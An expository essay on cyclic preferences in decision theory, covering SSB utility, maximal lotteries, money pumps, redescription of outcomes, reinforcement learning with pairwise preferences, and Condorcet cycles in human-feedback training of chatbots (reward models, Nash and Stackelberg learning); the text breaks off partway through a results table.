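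Brandl and Brandt prove that preferences over lotteries have this form exactly when they satisfy continuity, convexity and symmetry. Continuity means that a strict preference survives any small enough change in the probabilities. Convexity means, for instance, that an agent that prefers both lotteries p and r to lottery q also prefers any mixture of p and r to q. Symmetry is a technical condition that makes the preference for p over q as strong as the dispreference for q over p. Fishburn said he wasn't sure whether to regard symmetry as a testable hypothesis or a convention.

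Adding transitivity to these conditions gives weighted expected utility, which scores each lottery by dividing one expectation by another. Adding independence as well gives ordinary expected utility. Gilbert and Spanjaard show that weighted expected utility can explain Allais's choices. Those choices are therefore a reason to give up independence, but not to allow cycles.

Bilinear utility must be modified to represent preferences among the bets on the horse race. As separate lotteries, the three cards are identical, and skew-symmetry makes φ(p, p) zero, which means indifference. Fishburn and LaValle (1987), in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, therefore apply φ within each state and then average over the states, as regret theory does. Fishburn describes a similar method that compares options with several attributes by adding up a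 number for each attribute. It can represent someone who compares three possible spouses by intelligence, looks and wealth, and prefers whoever is ahead on two of the three.

### Why a best lottery exists

None of the three cards is best, but there is always a lottery over them such that the agent prefers no other lottery to it. The proof treats φ as the payoffs of a game. The first player chooses a lottery p, the second chooses a lottery q, and the second pays the first φ(p, q). Such a game has a value V, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. The first player has a lottery that guarantees her an average payoff of at least V, and the second has one that keeps the first player's average from exceeding V.

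Skew-symmetry puts both players in the same position. If the first can guarantee herself at least V, so can the second, and since one player's gain is the other's loss, V can't be positive. If the second can hold the first to at most V, the first can do the same to the second, so V can't be negative. V is therefore zero, and the first player has a lottery p with φ(p, q) ≥ 0 for every q. The second player only represents the other lotteries the agent could have chosen.

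Economists call this a maximal lottery, and *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) also uses the name "von Neumann winner". With the numbers 3, 2 and 1, it gives rock with probability 1/3, scissors with probability 1/6 and paper with probability 1/2. Comparing it with each card gives

φ(p, A) = 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × (−3) + 1/2 × 1 = 0

φ(p, B) = 1/3 × 3 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/2 × (−2) = 0

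φ(p, C) = 1/3 × (−1) + 1/6 × 2 + 1/2 × 0 = 0

Each card's probability is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. Paper has the highest probability because the preference for rock over scissors is the strongest. If all three preferences were equally strong, each card would have a probability of 1/3.

The lottery ties with every card, and so with every other lottery over the cards. It is best only in the sense that the agent doesn't prefer any other lottery to it. Brandl and Brandt point out that this complete tie happens only when the best lottery includes every option. If we added a blank card that the agent liked less than the other three, the agent would strictly prefer the lottery to the blank card.

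Some mixtures don't require a lottery. In another of Brandl and Brandt's examples, a hundred delegates have cyclic majority preferences over proposals for dividing a budget among education, transport, health and the military. The best mixture is one sixth of the first proposal, one sixth of the second and two thirds of the third. The delegates can carry it out by splitting the money, with 25 per cent for education and 30 per cent for health.

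### Existence and consistency without transitivity

The economist Hugo Sonnenschein had already proved a more general result in 1971, which doesn't require a function φ. If preferences are continuous and convex, every non-empty, compact, convex set of options contains at least one option to which the agent prefers no other in the set. A convex set includes all mixtures of its members, and a compact set of lotteries includes its boundary. Three separate cards aren't a convex set, but the set of all lotteries over them is. Continuity and convexity together guarantee such an option in these sets, as the absence of cycles does in a finite list.

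Brandl and Brandt add that an agent can choose consistently in this setting, in the sense of meeting two conditions. Contraction requires that an option chosen from a large menu is also chosen from any smaller menu that includes it. Expansion requires that an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen from the menu containing both and all mixtures of their contents. Amartya Sen had shown that, for finite menus, choices meet two such conditions exactly when they maximise a preference relation, which then has to be free of cycles. Brandl and Brandt prove that, for convex menus, choices meet both conditions exactly when they maximise some continuous and convex preference relation, which may contain cycles.

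This consistency applies to choices between lotteries, but the resulting cards can look less consistent. If only rock, paper and their mixtures are available, the agent chooses paper for certain. Once scissors is also available, it chooses a lottery that gives it rock a third of the time. Someone who saw only the final cards would sometimes see the agent take rock after scissors was added, even though paper was still available.

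Some economic results also hold without transitivity. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) studies a market in which people use equal amounts of artificial money to buy chances of receiving indivisible objects. For any continuous and convex preferences, the market has an equilibrium in which nobody prefers another person's lottery and no other assignment would be better for everyone. But the paper also gives an example with three people in which any envy-free assignment could be changed to benefit someone and harm no one. This can't happen when everyone has two-argument utilities and transitive preferences between single objects.

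### The costs

Independence fails, and a coin toss can reverse a preference. The agent prefers scissors to paper, since φ(B, C) = 2. Now compare an even chance of rock or scissors with an even chance of rock or paper:

φ(½A + ½B, ½A + ½C) = ¼(0 − 1 − 3 + 2) = −½

The agent prefers the lottery with paper to an otherwise identical lottery with scissors, even though it prefers scissors to paper. Defenders can reply that many people violate independence anyway. They can also use the state-by-state theory, which avoids this reversal if one coin decides both lotteries. On heads, both lotteries give rock, so the comparison contributes nothing. On tails, the agent compares scissors with paper and prefers scissors.

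A menu without mixtures may have no best option. Gilbert and Spanjaard suggest choosing the option whose largest loss to any rival is smallest. If rock loses to paper by 1, paper loses to scissors by 2, and scissors loses to rock by 3, the rule selects rock, although the agent still prefers paper to rock. An agent willing to randomise can make its own mixture by rolling a die and taking rock on a one or two, scissors on a three, and paper on anything higher.

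But after the die lands, the agent would still like to swap. If a five tells it to take paper, for example, it would rather have scissors. Brandl and Brandt reply to the money pump that the agent could pick its favourite lottery and refuse to trade it, but this works only until the draw. After that the agent holds a card, and the dealer can offer the one it prefers. Gustafsson's money pump, which uses a ticket for an equal chance of each card, relies on such offers. That ticket is the agent's favourite lottery when its three preferences are equally strong. The agent is safe only if it cannot trade the prize after the draw, as when the prize is a meal that it eats at once, or if it can commit itself to keeping the result.

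Two-argument utility also requires more numbers than a single score. With six items there are 63 non-empty sets, so a single score needs 63 numbers and a two-argument utility needs 1,953, one for each pair of sets. In *Learning and Optimizing with an SSB Representation of Intransitive Preferences on Sets*, Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and Spanjaard reduce this number by learning a model with few non-zero terms. When the data came from a two-argument utility, models with terms for at most two items at a time had a total error below a fifth of the total strength of preference.

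### Planning backward

An agent that maximises expected utility can find its best plan by backward induction, because every part of an optimal plan is itself optimal. In reinforcement learning, the same principle gives the Bellman equation:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × the average V of the next state]

Here V(s) is the highest expected return available from state s. The equation gives each state one value, which does not depend on what the agent could have had elsewhere.

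When an agent with cyclic preferences plans by working backward from its last choice, the outcome depends on the order of the decisions. Suppose it prefers rock to scissors, scissors to paper, and paper to rock, and it can take rock now or wait and then choose between scissors and paper. It would choose scissors later, and it prefers rock to scissors, so it takes rock. By the same reasoning, it takes scissors or paper if that is offered first and the other two are left for later.

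Working backward can also select a plan other than the one the agent prefers at the start. Suppose the agent gets rock if a coin lands heads and chooses between scissors and paper if it lands tails. When it chooses, it prefers scissors. But if it compares the two plans beforehand as separate lotteries, the calculation above shows that it prefers the plan of taking paper. Gilbert and Spanjaard state more generally that the principle behind the Bellman equation doesn't hold for two-argument utility.

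LaValle and Fishburn (1987), in *Decision Analysis Under States-Additive SSB Preferences*, replace backward recursion with a table of complete plans and find the best mixture of them by linear programming. When preferences are transitive, their state-by-state theory reduces to expected utility, and the agent can work backward as usual. The number of plans grows very quickly with the size of the decision tree, but Gilbert and Spanjaard show that a linear program can find the best randomised plan without listing them all, in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Finding the best plan without randomisation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

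Their solution still uses backward recursion for part of the problem. For a fixed lottery q, φ(x, q) is an ordinary utility function of x, so an agent can work backward to find the plan that does best against q. The difficulty is that q is itself one of the plans being compared. The agent must also keep to the plan it chose at the start, even if that means taking paper on tails when it prefers scissors. The theory therefore works best for a resolute agent, and it has the same difficulties as resolute choice.

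Backward recursion seems to depend more on transitivity than on a reward function. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) prove in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* that a version of the Bellman equation holds for some goals that no reward function can express, such as avoiding an unacceptable risk whatever else must be given up. But they assume that preferences are transitive.

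Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) later drop that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state over the long run. They compare two policies by drawing a state and action from each and averaging the two-argument utility over these draws. They prove that some policy is unbeaten in this comparison and needs no memory, although it may have to randomise. A linear program finds it in polynomial time. The result requires that, for each fixed policy, the agent always ends up in the same part of the environment, regardless of chance or where it starts.

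The approximate algorithm needed for large problems repeatedly improves a policy by comparing it with itself. In each round, it scores every state and action by how they compare, on average, with what the current policy does. These scores act as an ordinary reward, so standard reinforcement learning methods can estimate long-term values from them. The algorithm then updates the policy, which changes the scores for the next round. The average of the policies approaches an unbeaten one, and the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

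Colaço Carr and colleagues tested the method on 13 simulated robot tasks, most of them up to 2,048 steps long, and concluded that it learns more efficiently than an earlier method for pairwise preferences. Only two of the tasks involved cycles, and the other eleven had ordinary rewards. In one of the two, one moment of a robot's walk was preferred to another if it was better on two of three features. The best policy for that task gives equal time to each feature.

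## Whether redescribing the options removes the cycle

Fishburn allowed cycles by giving up transitivity. The alternative is to keep transitivity and redescribe the options. On this view, an agent that seems to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A has described its options too coarsely. "A when B was the alternative" may differ from "A when C was the alternative". If so, the agent has four options, and its preferences among them don't form a cycle.

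### Maurice's holiday

In John Broome's example, a man called Maurice can stay at home (A), visit Rome (B) or go mountaineering (C). Filipović (2024) sets out Maurice's reasons in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Maurice prefers home to Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to home because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay in. Turning them down for Rome seems cultured to him rather than cowardly.

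These preferences form a cycle, but they are easy to understand. If we redescribe the options so that cowardice is part of what Maurice gets, he prefers home without cowardice to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home with cowardice. The utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent this order.

Sometimes the list of options also changes what the agent knows. In an example of Amartya Sen's, someone would rather have tea at an acquaintance's house than stay away. When the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays away. No ranking of tea, cocaine and staying away fits both choices, but her choices are reasonable. She learned something about the house from the second invitation, so she no longer sees having tea there as the same option.

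### Broome's limit on redescription

The problem with redescribing the options is that it also removes the cycle from preferences that make no sense. Filipović describes an investor, Herb, who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer but likes it when Renault is. If "Fiat beside Renault" and "Fiat beside Volkswagen" count as different options, Herb's preferences are transitive too.

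Labelling each option with the alternative it is compared against makes any set of pairwise preferences transitive. Transitivity only constrains comparisons that share an option, and each labelled option appears in just one comparison. Ten options form 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible patterns of strict preference. Only about 3.6 million of these, or one in ten million, are transitive before relabelling, but all of them are afterwards. The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that if nothing limits such reinterpretation, "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

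Broome limits redescription by counting two outcomes as different when something about them "makes it rational to have a preference between them", and as the same otherwise. Cowardice makes staying at home a different outcome if staying really would be cowardly, because it would then be a worse way to spend the holiday. Owning Fiat shares is the same outcome for Herb whether or not Volkswagen is on his list, because Volkswagen's presence there doesn't affect what the shares will earn.

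Many decision theorists follow David Hume in holding that no preference is irrational by itself, and that reason can only object to preferences that don't fit together. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, argues that this position is unstable. To stop transitivity from becoming empty, Humeans must limit redescription by saying that rationality requires indifference between certain outcomes. But this limit forbids some preferences by themselves, which contradicts their position.

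It is also hard to say which differences count as a change of outcome. Suppose Maurice chooses the mountains over home because at home he would spend the evening watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly. Does feeling silly make staying at home a different outcome? Filipović points out that we can't tell whether feeling silly changes the value of the evening without first deciding whether Maurice may rationally care about it, and the limit was supposed to let us decide that.

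Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, distinguish two meanings of Broome's phrase "makes it rational". In the weaker sense, a dislike of cowardice only has to make Maurice's choices consistent. In the stronger sense, the dislike itself has to be justified, which requires working out what counts as cowardly and why it matters. The weaker sense is open to an objection from the philosopher James Dreier. Even if a dislike of cowardice could explain Maurice's choices, he may not have one. He may have failed to notice that his preferences are cyclic.

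Dreier's own test is to ask Maurice about a choice he will never face, between mountaineering and staying at home without being a coward. Transitivity requires Maurice to prefer staying at home in that case, so it still rules out some preferences. But Herb can pass the test by saying that he prefers Fiat-as-offered-beside-Renault to Volkswagen. Filipović objects that adding imaginary preferences doesn't make Herb's actual ones any less circular.

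### Gustafsson's principle

Gustafsson needs a limit of this kind for his money pumps. He treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them, which is close to Broome's rule. He uses it partly to deal with preferences that no dealer could exploit. Suppose Maurice prefers mountaineering even to "home when the only alternative is Rome". His preferences are still cyclic after the redescription, but nobody can offer him a choice between these two, because if mountaineering is available, Rome isn't the only alternative. Gustafsson replies that Maurice may care about cowardice but not about the list of alternatives as such. "Home when the only alternative is Rome" is therefore the same outcome as "home without being a coward", which someone could offer him alongside mountaineering.

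The principle seems to have trouble with small differences. A drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, seems required to be indifferent between the cups in each pair. That would make all three cups the same outcome, although she can taste the difference between one lump and three. Gustafsson answers that she can tell the cups in each pair apart indirectly, by comparing both with the third cup, much like the man with Quinn's device.

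A more serious objection is that the principle assumes the conclusion. In the upfront money pump, the card collector pays a cent for her own rock card because she prefers A− to scissors. But if she minds paying for what she could have kept, "A− when A was free" may be worse for her than scissors, in which case she refuses the first offer. Gustafsson replies, as before, that lost opportunities no longer matter, so she must be indifferent between this outcome and plain A−. At the first offer she hasn't yet lost the opportunity to keep the rock card for free, so he adds that she can foresee she won't keep it and should already disregard that opportunity. He acknowledges that such restrictions depart from a purely formal decision theory. The pump therefore shows her to be irrational only if we have already ruled out minding paying for what she could have kept.

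The charge is right about the method, but it does little to help Herb, because almost nobody thinks an investor who wants only returns has reason to care which other shares were on the list. The charge matters most for feelings such as regret and pride. Once we decide whether regret is a good reason for a choice, we have already decided whether the choices that regret theory predicts are reasonable, before applying transitivity.

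Filipović thinks every limit on redescription will run into one of two problems. If the agent's own concerns decide which differences count, Herb's preferences pass, because the pairing matters to Herb. If something else decides, we need a separate theory of what people may care about, and rationality is no longer just consistency. He suggests giving up fine redescription and accepting that transitivity applies only in some areas of life. It could then apply to Herb's preferences but not to Maurice's.

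Even a reasonable redescription may fail to explain the choices it is meant to defend. Baccelli and Mongin show this with Allais's choices, which violate independence. A common defence is that winning nothing hurts more in the first choice, where the other option was a sure prize, so "nothing with regret" is a different outcome from "nothing". But suppose one draw from a hundred numbered balls settles both lotteries. In each of Allais's two choices, there is one ball on which the riskier lottery pays nothing and the safer one pays its prize. If regret depends on what the other lottery would have paid on the same ball, it is equally strong in both choices and can't explain why people switch to the riskier lottery in the second. Baccelli and Mongin want a redescribed principle to imply the puzzling choices, and object when it survives only because it no longer applies to them. Labelling each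 option with its alternative is open to the same objection, because it saves transitivity only by making it no longer apply to the cyclic choices.

### A reward for the choice itself

Redescription works in reinforcement learning too. In the earlier example of a reward for cyclic choices, the state is the pair of cards on offer and the action is the card the agent takes:

| Cards on offer | Reward for taking the first | Reward for taking the second |
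|---|---|---|
| Rock (A), scissors (B) | 1 | 0 |
| Scissors (B), paper (C) | 1 | 0 |
| Paper (C), rock (A) | 1 | 0 |

The next pair comes up at random, whatever the agent does, and the reward is an ordinary scalar Markov reward. The best policy always takes the first card, so its choices are cyclic. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

This doesn't contradict the proof that no score can reproduce a cycle, because that proof covers only scores that give each card a single number. The table has six numbers, one for each card in each pair. Rock gets 1 when paired with scissors and 0 when paired with paper. The reward depends on both the menu and the choice, so no card has a score of its own.

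The table also gives a two-argument utility φ, the reward for taking the first card minus the reward for taking the second, with φ(A, B) = φ(B, C) = φ(C, A) = 1. So for a single choice between two cards, Fishburn's approach and redescription use the same information and make the same predictions. They differ only in whether they describe the preferences as cyclic or as transitive over a longer list of options.

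The two differ when one choice follows another, because a reinforcement learning agent adds up its rewards. Suppose the agent holds rock and a dealer offers paper for it, then scissors for the paper, then rock for the scissors, charging a cent each time. Let each swap earn a reward of 1 and each cent be worth 0.01, and ignore discounting. Three swaps earn 3 − 0.03 = 2.97, and refusing them all earns 0. The agent ends with the card it started with and three cents less, but it has done well by its own standard because it values making the choices more than the money it paid. AI Impacts, a research group, compares such an agent to an airline passenger, who pays to travel and isn't worried if the airline claims to have money-pumped her.

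If the dealer offers the whole round in advance for three cents, the agent with the reward table accepts, but a collector with cyclic preferences among the cards refuses, because she prefers her rock card to the same card with three cents less.

The table also gives the wrong answer when the agent can choose which pair to face next. It would take rock from the first pair and scissors from the second. If it cared about the cards and preferred rock to scissors, it would ask for the first pair, but both pairs earn 1, so it is indifferent. Changing the numbers doesn't help. To match the preferences among the cards, the first pair would have to be worth more than the second, the second more than the third (from which the agent takes paper), and the third more than the first, which is the original cycle with pairs in place of cards. We could remove this cycle by also rewarding the choice between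 pairs, but the same problem would return when the agent could choose which of those choices to face.

### Utility over whole histories

If outcomes can include the menu, they can also include everything else that has happened. Every policy then maximises expected utility for some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to a history if every action in it is one the policy might have taken, and 0 otherwise. The policy is certain to get 1, and no policy can get more. Since a history-dependent reward can reproduce any utility over finite histories, every policy also maximises some reward.

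The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point in an argument about advanced AI. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises it, any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising a utility function doesn't imply having a goal. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, whose utility function may assign 1 to whatever it actually does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues that, to an observer, any record of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that record above every other.

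Once the options are redescribed as whole histories, expected utility theory can fit any agent's behaviour, including that of the card collector and the twitching creature, but it no longer predicts what the agent will do. Suppose an agent has swapped rock for paper a hundred times. Of the utility functions over histories that fit those swaps equally well, some rank another swap above a refusal and others rank it below. The axioms still require a consistent ranking of all possible histories, but an observer sees only the history that happens.

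### Restoring the content

An obvious reply is that an agent's utility should depend on the state of the world, not on how it came about. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* examines this reply using the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to continue to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco.

If reward depends only on which city the traveller is in, the circular trip can't be the best plan, because staying in the city with the highest reward earns at least as much and saves the fares. If utility depends on the whole journey, the traveller may simply like going round. So restricting reward to the current city does restore some content to the theory, since the circular trip is then a mistake.

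But the essay, published in 2019, argues that the restriction also excludes sensible goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world need show whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. No theorem about coherence says that utility must depend on snapshots, either. Nor does the traveller ever return to exactly the same state. She comes back older, perhaps sunburnt, and with new memories. To say that she is back where she started, we have to decide that these differences don't count, which is the problem Broome's limit was supposed to solve. (The essay's author later lost confidence in its two definitions of coherence but stood by the broad argument.)

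Another reply is to allow any outcomes but require a simple utility function. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz favours the broader approach of keeping the expected utility rule and constraining the utility function, though he grants that changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes. Requiring simplicity does exclude a great deal. It takes about 22 bits to specify one ranking of ten options, but 45 to specify an arbitrary pattern of preferences among them. A utility function that lists the right action after every possible history is longer still, and at least as long as a list of the behaviour it should explain.

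However, preferring simple utility functions doesn't exclude the problem cases. The reward table for rock, scissors and paper follows one short rule, "take the card that beats the other". "One point for every twitch" is shorter than almost any goal a person has. The preference for simplicity therefore counts against arbitrary behaviour, but hardly against a regular cycle.

Transitivity can therefore be informative or easy to defend, but not both. If only the cards and the money count as outcomes, transitivity forbids the collector's cycle. But it then relies on the substantive assumption that what an agent turned down never affects how much it wants what it took, and Maurice is a plausible exception. If the menu and the history also count, Maurice is no longer an exception, but transitivity forbids almost no observable behaviour. Anyone who uses transitivity to predict behaviour has to specify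 the outcomes beforehand and give evidence that the agent cares about no finer distinctions. For the card trader, one relevant test is whether it pays for the whole round in advance.

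## The case from pooled human feedback for replacing the reward model

Redescription is an attempt to explain a cycle in one agent's preferences. Chatbot developers can face a different kind of cycle because they train on the pooled judgements of many people. A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member has a consistent ranking. Suppose three people rank three answers to the same prompt, labelled rock (A), scissors (B) and paper (C).

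| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
| 2 | Scissors | Paper | Rock |
| 3 | Paper | Rock | Scissors |

In a group of three, persons 1 and 3 prefer rock to scissors, 1 and 2 prefer scissors to paper, and 2 and 3 prefer paper to rock. Each preference in the cycle therefore has a two-thirds majority. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and such a cycle is now called a Condorcet cycle. The money-pump argument and redescription don't resolve it, because no individual in the group has cyclic preferences to correct or explain.

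### How pooled comparisons become one score

Developers train a language model to predict text, fine-tune it on answers written by experts, and then collect comparisons of answers to train a reward model (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). For example, if a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment, a labeller may prefer a polite apology to an answer that suggests saying "you were busy". The record includes the preferred answer but not the labeller's identity, so everyone's comparisons go into one pool.

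When developers train the chatbot on the resulting reward, a penalty keeps it close to the model they started from, called the reference model. The best trade-off gives each answer y a probability proportional to

μ(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where μ(y) is its probability under the reference model, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. As the penalty gets weaker, the chatbot concentrates on the answer with the highest reward, and with no penalty it gives only that answer.

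The majority preferences of the three people above form a cycle, so no reward function can match them all. With equal data on every pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives the three answers the same score, but a tiny change in the group breaks the tie. If 34 per cent of people have the first ranking and 33 per cent have each of the others, rock gets the highest score. If the extra 1 per cent have the second ranking instead, scissors gets the highest score. A chatbot trained without a penalty would switch from always answering rock to always answering scissors. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) use a similar example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* to argue that reward training is too sensitive to the mix of people who give feedback.

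A reward model can also get a majority wrong when there is no cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give an example with five labellers. Two rank the answers rock, scissors, paper, and three rank them paper, rock, scissors. Paper beats each of the other answers by three votes to two. But rock wins seven of its ten comparisons, because everyone prefers it to scissors, while paper wins only six. The Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks rock above paper, against the majority. Scores of 3 for paper, 2 for rock and 1 for scissors would match every majority, so the error comes from the Bradley–Terry model, not from the use of scores.

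### When a score can match every majority

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair of answers divides people exactly in half, some reward function gives the majority's choice the higher score in every pair if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. The scores don't have to predict the size of any majority, so the theorem applies to every kind of reward model. Cycles are also the only obstacle to scoring one agent's strict preferences.

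Checking the answers three at a time is enough to tell whether majority preferences contain a cycle. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. If a majority also prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If a majority prefers A to C instead, then A, C and D form one. By the same argument, any longer cycle also contains a cycle of three.

A cycle doesn't always affect which answer comes out best. It can exist alongside a Condorcet winner, an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. In another example from the paper, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the vote. No reward model can match the whole cycle, but with equal data on every pair, the Bradley–Terry model puts the fourth answer first because that answer has the highest average win rate. A chatbot trained on that reward would learn to give the Condorcet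 winner. A cycle among the top answers would do more damage, and there is always one when there are no ties and no Condorcet winner.

### How likely cycles are

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows, if people's rankings are random. With at least three labellers and n answers, and every ranking equally likely, the chance of a cycle is at least

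1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂.

The case of three labellers shows why. Each labeller can rank any three answers in six ways, which makes 216 combinations. Twelve of these produce a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. If all the answers are divided into separate groups of three, the rankings within one group are independent of those within another, so the chance that no group has a cycle is 17/18 raised to the power of the number of groups. This is 56 per cent for 30 answers and about 0.3 per cent for 300.

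The paper extends the result to answers of unequal quality using the Luce model, which gives each answer a positive weight. Each labeller ranks the answers by picking a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the chance of a cycle still approaches 1 exponentially, but the constants now depend on those bounds and on the number of labellers.

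These theorems are less damaging to reward models than they sound. In them, a single cycle anywhere among the answers counts as a failure. If three labellers rank the answers at random, the expected share of triples that form a cycle is 1 in 18, however many answers there are, and scores can match the majorities in each of the other triples taken alone. Fixed bounds on the weights also mean that a labeller always has some minimum chance of ranking the worst answer above the best, which is implausible if one answer is helpful and the other is gibberish.

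A more serious limitation is that the number of labellers stays fixed while the number of answers grows. Under the Luce model, the chance that a random labeller prefers answer i to answer j is

λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of λ as the score. If the weights are all different, a large enough population therefore has no cycle, and a reward model can represent its preferences exactly. The cycles come from small panels whose majorities differ by chance from those of the population. Liu and colleagues reply that in practice the number of labellers is finite, while a language model can generate any number of answers. But if developers want to represent the whole population, they have little reason to reproduce the accidents of one panel.

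The cycle among rock, scissors and paper would appear in a population of any size if a third of its members held each of the three rankings. To see how common such populations might be, Liu and colleagues drew random shares for the six possible rankings of three answers. About 6 per cent of the draws produced a cycle.

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) looked for cycles in a preference model built from HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 dialogues in which people had rated the answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They treated these five attributes as five annotators, counting lower complexity and verbosity as better, and trained a separate reward model for each. They then compared 20 answers to each prompt by majority vote among the five models. The majority preferences contained a cycle for 57 per cent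 of the prompts.

That is a high rate, but far below what random rankings would produce. Five random rankings of 20 answers would be expected to produce cycles in about 80 of the 1,140 possible triples. In the experiment, 43 per cent of the prompts had no cycle of any length, and another third had fewer than ten. The experiment also measured disagreement among attributes rather than among people, who may disagree more or less. The five models matched human ratings on only 59 to 78 per cent of held-out comparisons, and their errors could have created some cycles and hidden others.

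### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose a method called Nash learning from human feedback, which keeps the information about pairs instead of reducing it to scores. It starts with a preference model, which takes a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and returns P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a random person prefers y to y′. They built one by asking a language model which of two summaries was better and training its output to match human choices. A preference model can represent a cycle of three two-thirds majorities.

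A preference model also has a practical advantage when training goes through several rounds. A reward model's scores depend on which answers its training data compare, so developers may have to refit it when the chatbot starts giving different answers. A preference model with enough data and capacity doesn't have this problem, so developers can just add the new comparisons.

A preference model alone doesn't determine which answer the chatbot should give. Munos and colleagues therefore set up a game between two policies, π and π′. Each produces an answer, and the first policy's payoff is its average win rate:

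P(π ≻ π′) = the average of P(y ≻ y′) over answers y from π and y′ from π′

The two policies' payoffs sum to 1. The goal is to find a policy with the highest possible win rate against its strongest opponent. That policy is a maximal lottery over answers, so it wins at least half the time against every other policy. Two copies of it form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy.

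The game also penalizes both players for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is a number τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This penalty keeps the chatbot near the kinds of answers on which the preference model is likely to be accurate, and ensures that the game has only one equilibrium.

Finding the equilibrium takes some care. A chatbot that always trains to beat its current self may go round in circles, from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. The paper's algorithm, Nash-MD, uses an opponent partway between the current policy and the reference model. In each round it multiplies the opponent's probability for each answer by

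e^(η × the answer's win rate against that opponent)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number η controls the size of the step. Munos and colleagues prove that the divergence from the equilibrium shrinks at least in proportion to one over the number of rounds. For large language models they use an approximation, which samples one answer from each policy and makes the chatbot's answer more likely if its chance of winning, after the penalty, is above one half.

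Suppose 40 per cent of people have the first of the three rankings, 35 per cent the second and 25 per cent the third. Then 65 per cent prefer rock to scissors, 75 per cent prefer scissors to paper, and 60 per cent prefer paper to rock. Without penalties, the methods give different answers:

| Method | Answer |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model, with equal data on every pair | Always scissors |
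| Nash learning | Rock 50%, scissors 20%, paper 30% |
| Stackelberg learning | Rock, then paper if the user asks again, then scissors |

The reward model picks scissors because it has the highest average win rate, 55 per cent, even though 65 per cent of people prefer rock to scissors. Nash learning picks scissors least often.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or penalties, the equilibrium of Nash learning is a single answer if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise it mixes at least three answers, all from a top group whose members each beat every answer outside it. Some members of the group may never appear in the mixture. Under the paper's random-ranking models, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of answers, n, grows. With three labellers, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The number of labellers stays fixed as n grows, so this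 result doesn't show that large populations rarely have a Condorcet winner.

### Tests against reward models

Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with three billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. On the test set, the preference model matched the human choice about 78 per cent of the time and the reward model about 76 per cent. They then used each model to train a summariser for 10,000 steps and used a larger language model, PaLM 2, to compare the summaries.

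The best version of Nash learning beat the reward-trained summariser 59.8 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about 2 points. But the result depended heavily on the opponent used in training. A summariser trained against its current self won 48.9 per cent of its comparisons with the reward-trained one, and a summariser trained only against the reference model won 14.8 per cent. All of these used the same preference model. Munos and colleagues say the experiments illustrate the method and don't aim to show that it is superior.

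Pásztor and colleagues compared both approaches with their own, Stackelberg learning, in which a leader gives an answer and a follower sees it and tries to give a better one. The leader therefore looks for an answer that is hard to improve on. One language model can play both roles, with an instruction to improve the previous answer when it is the follower. Without penalties, neither role needs to choose at random.

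They trained a model with half a billion parameters on the HelpSteer2 prompts and judged the results with the five-attribute preference model.

| Training method | Win rate against the original model | Win rate against the reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | 59% | – |
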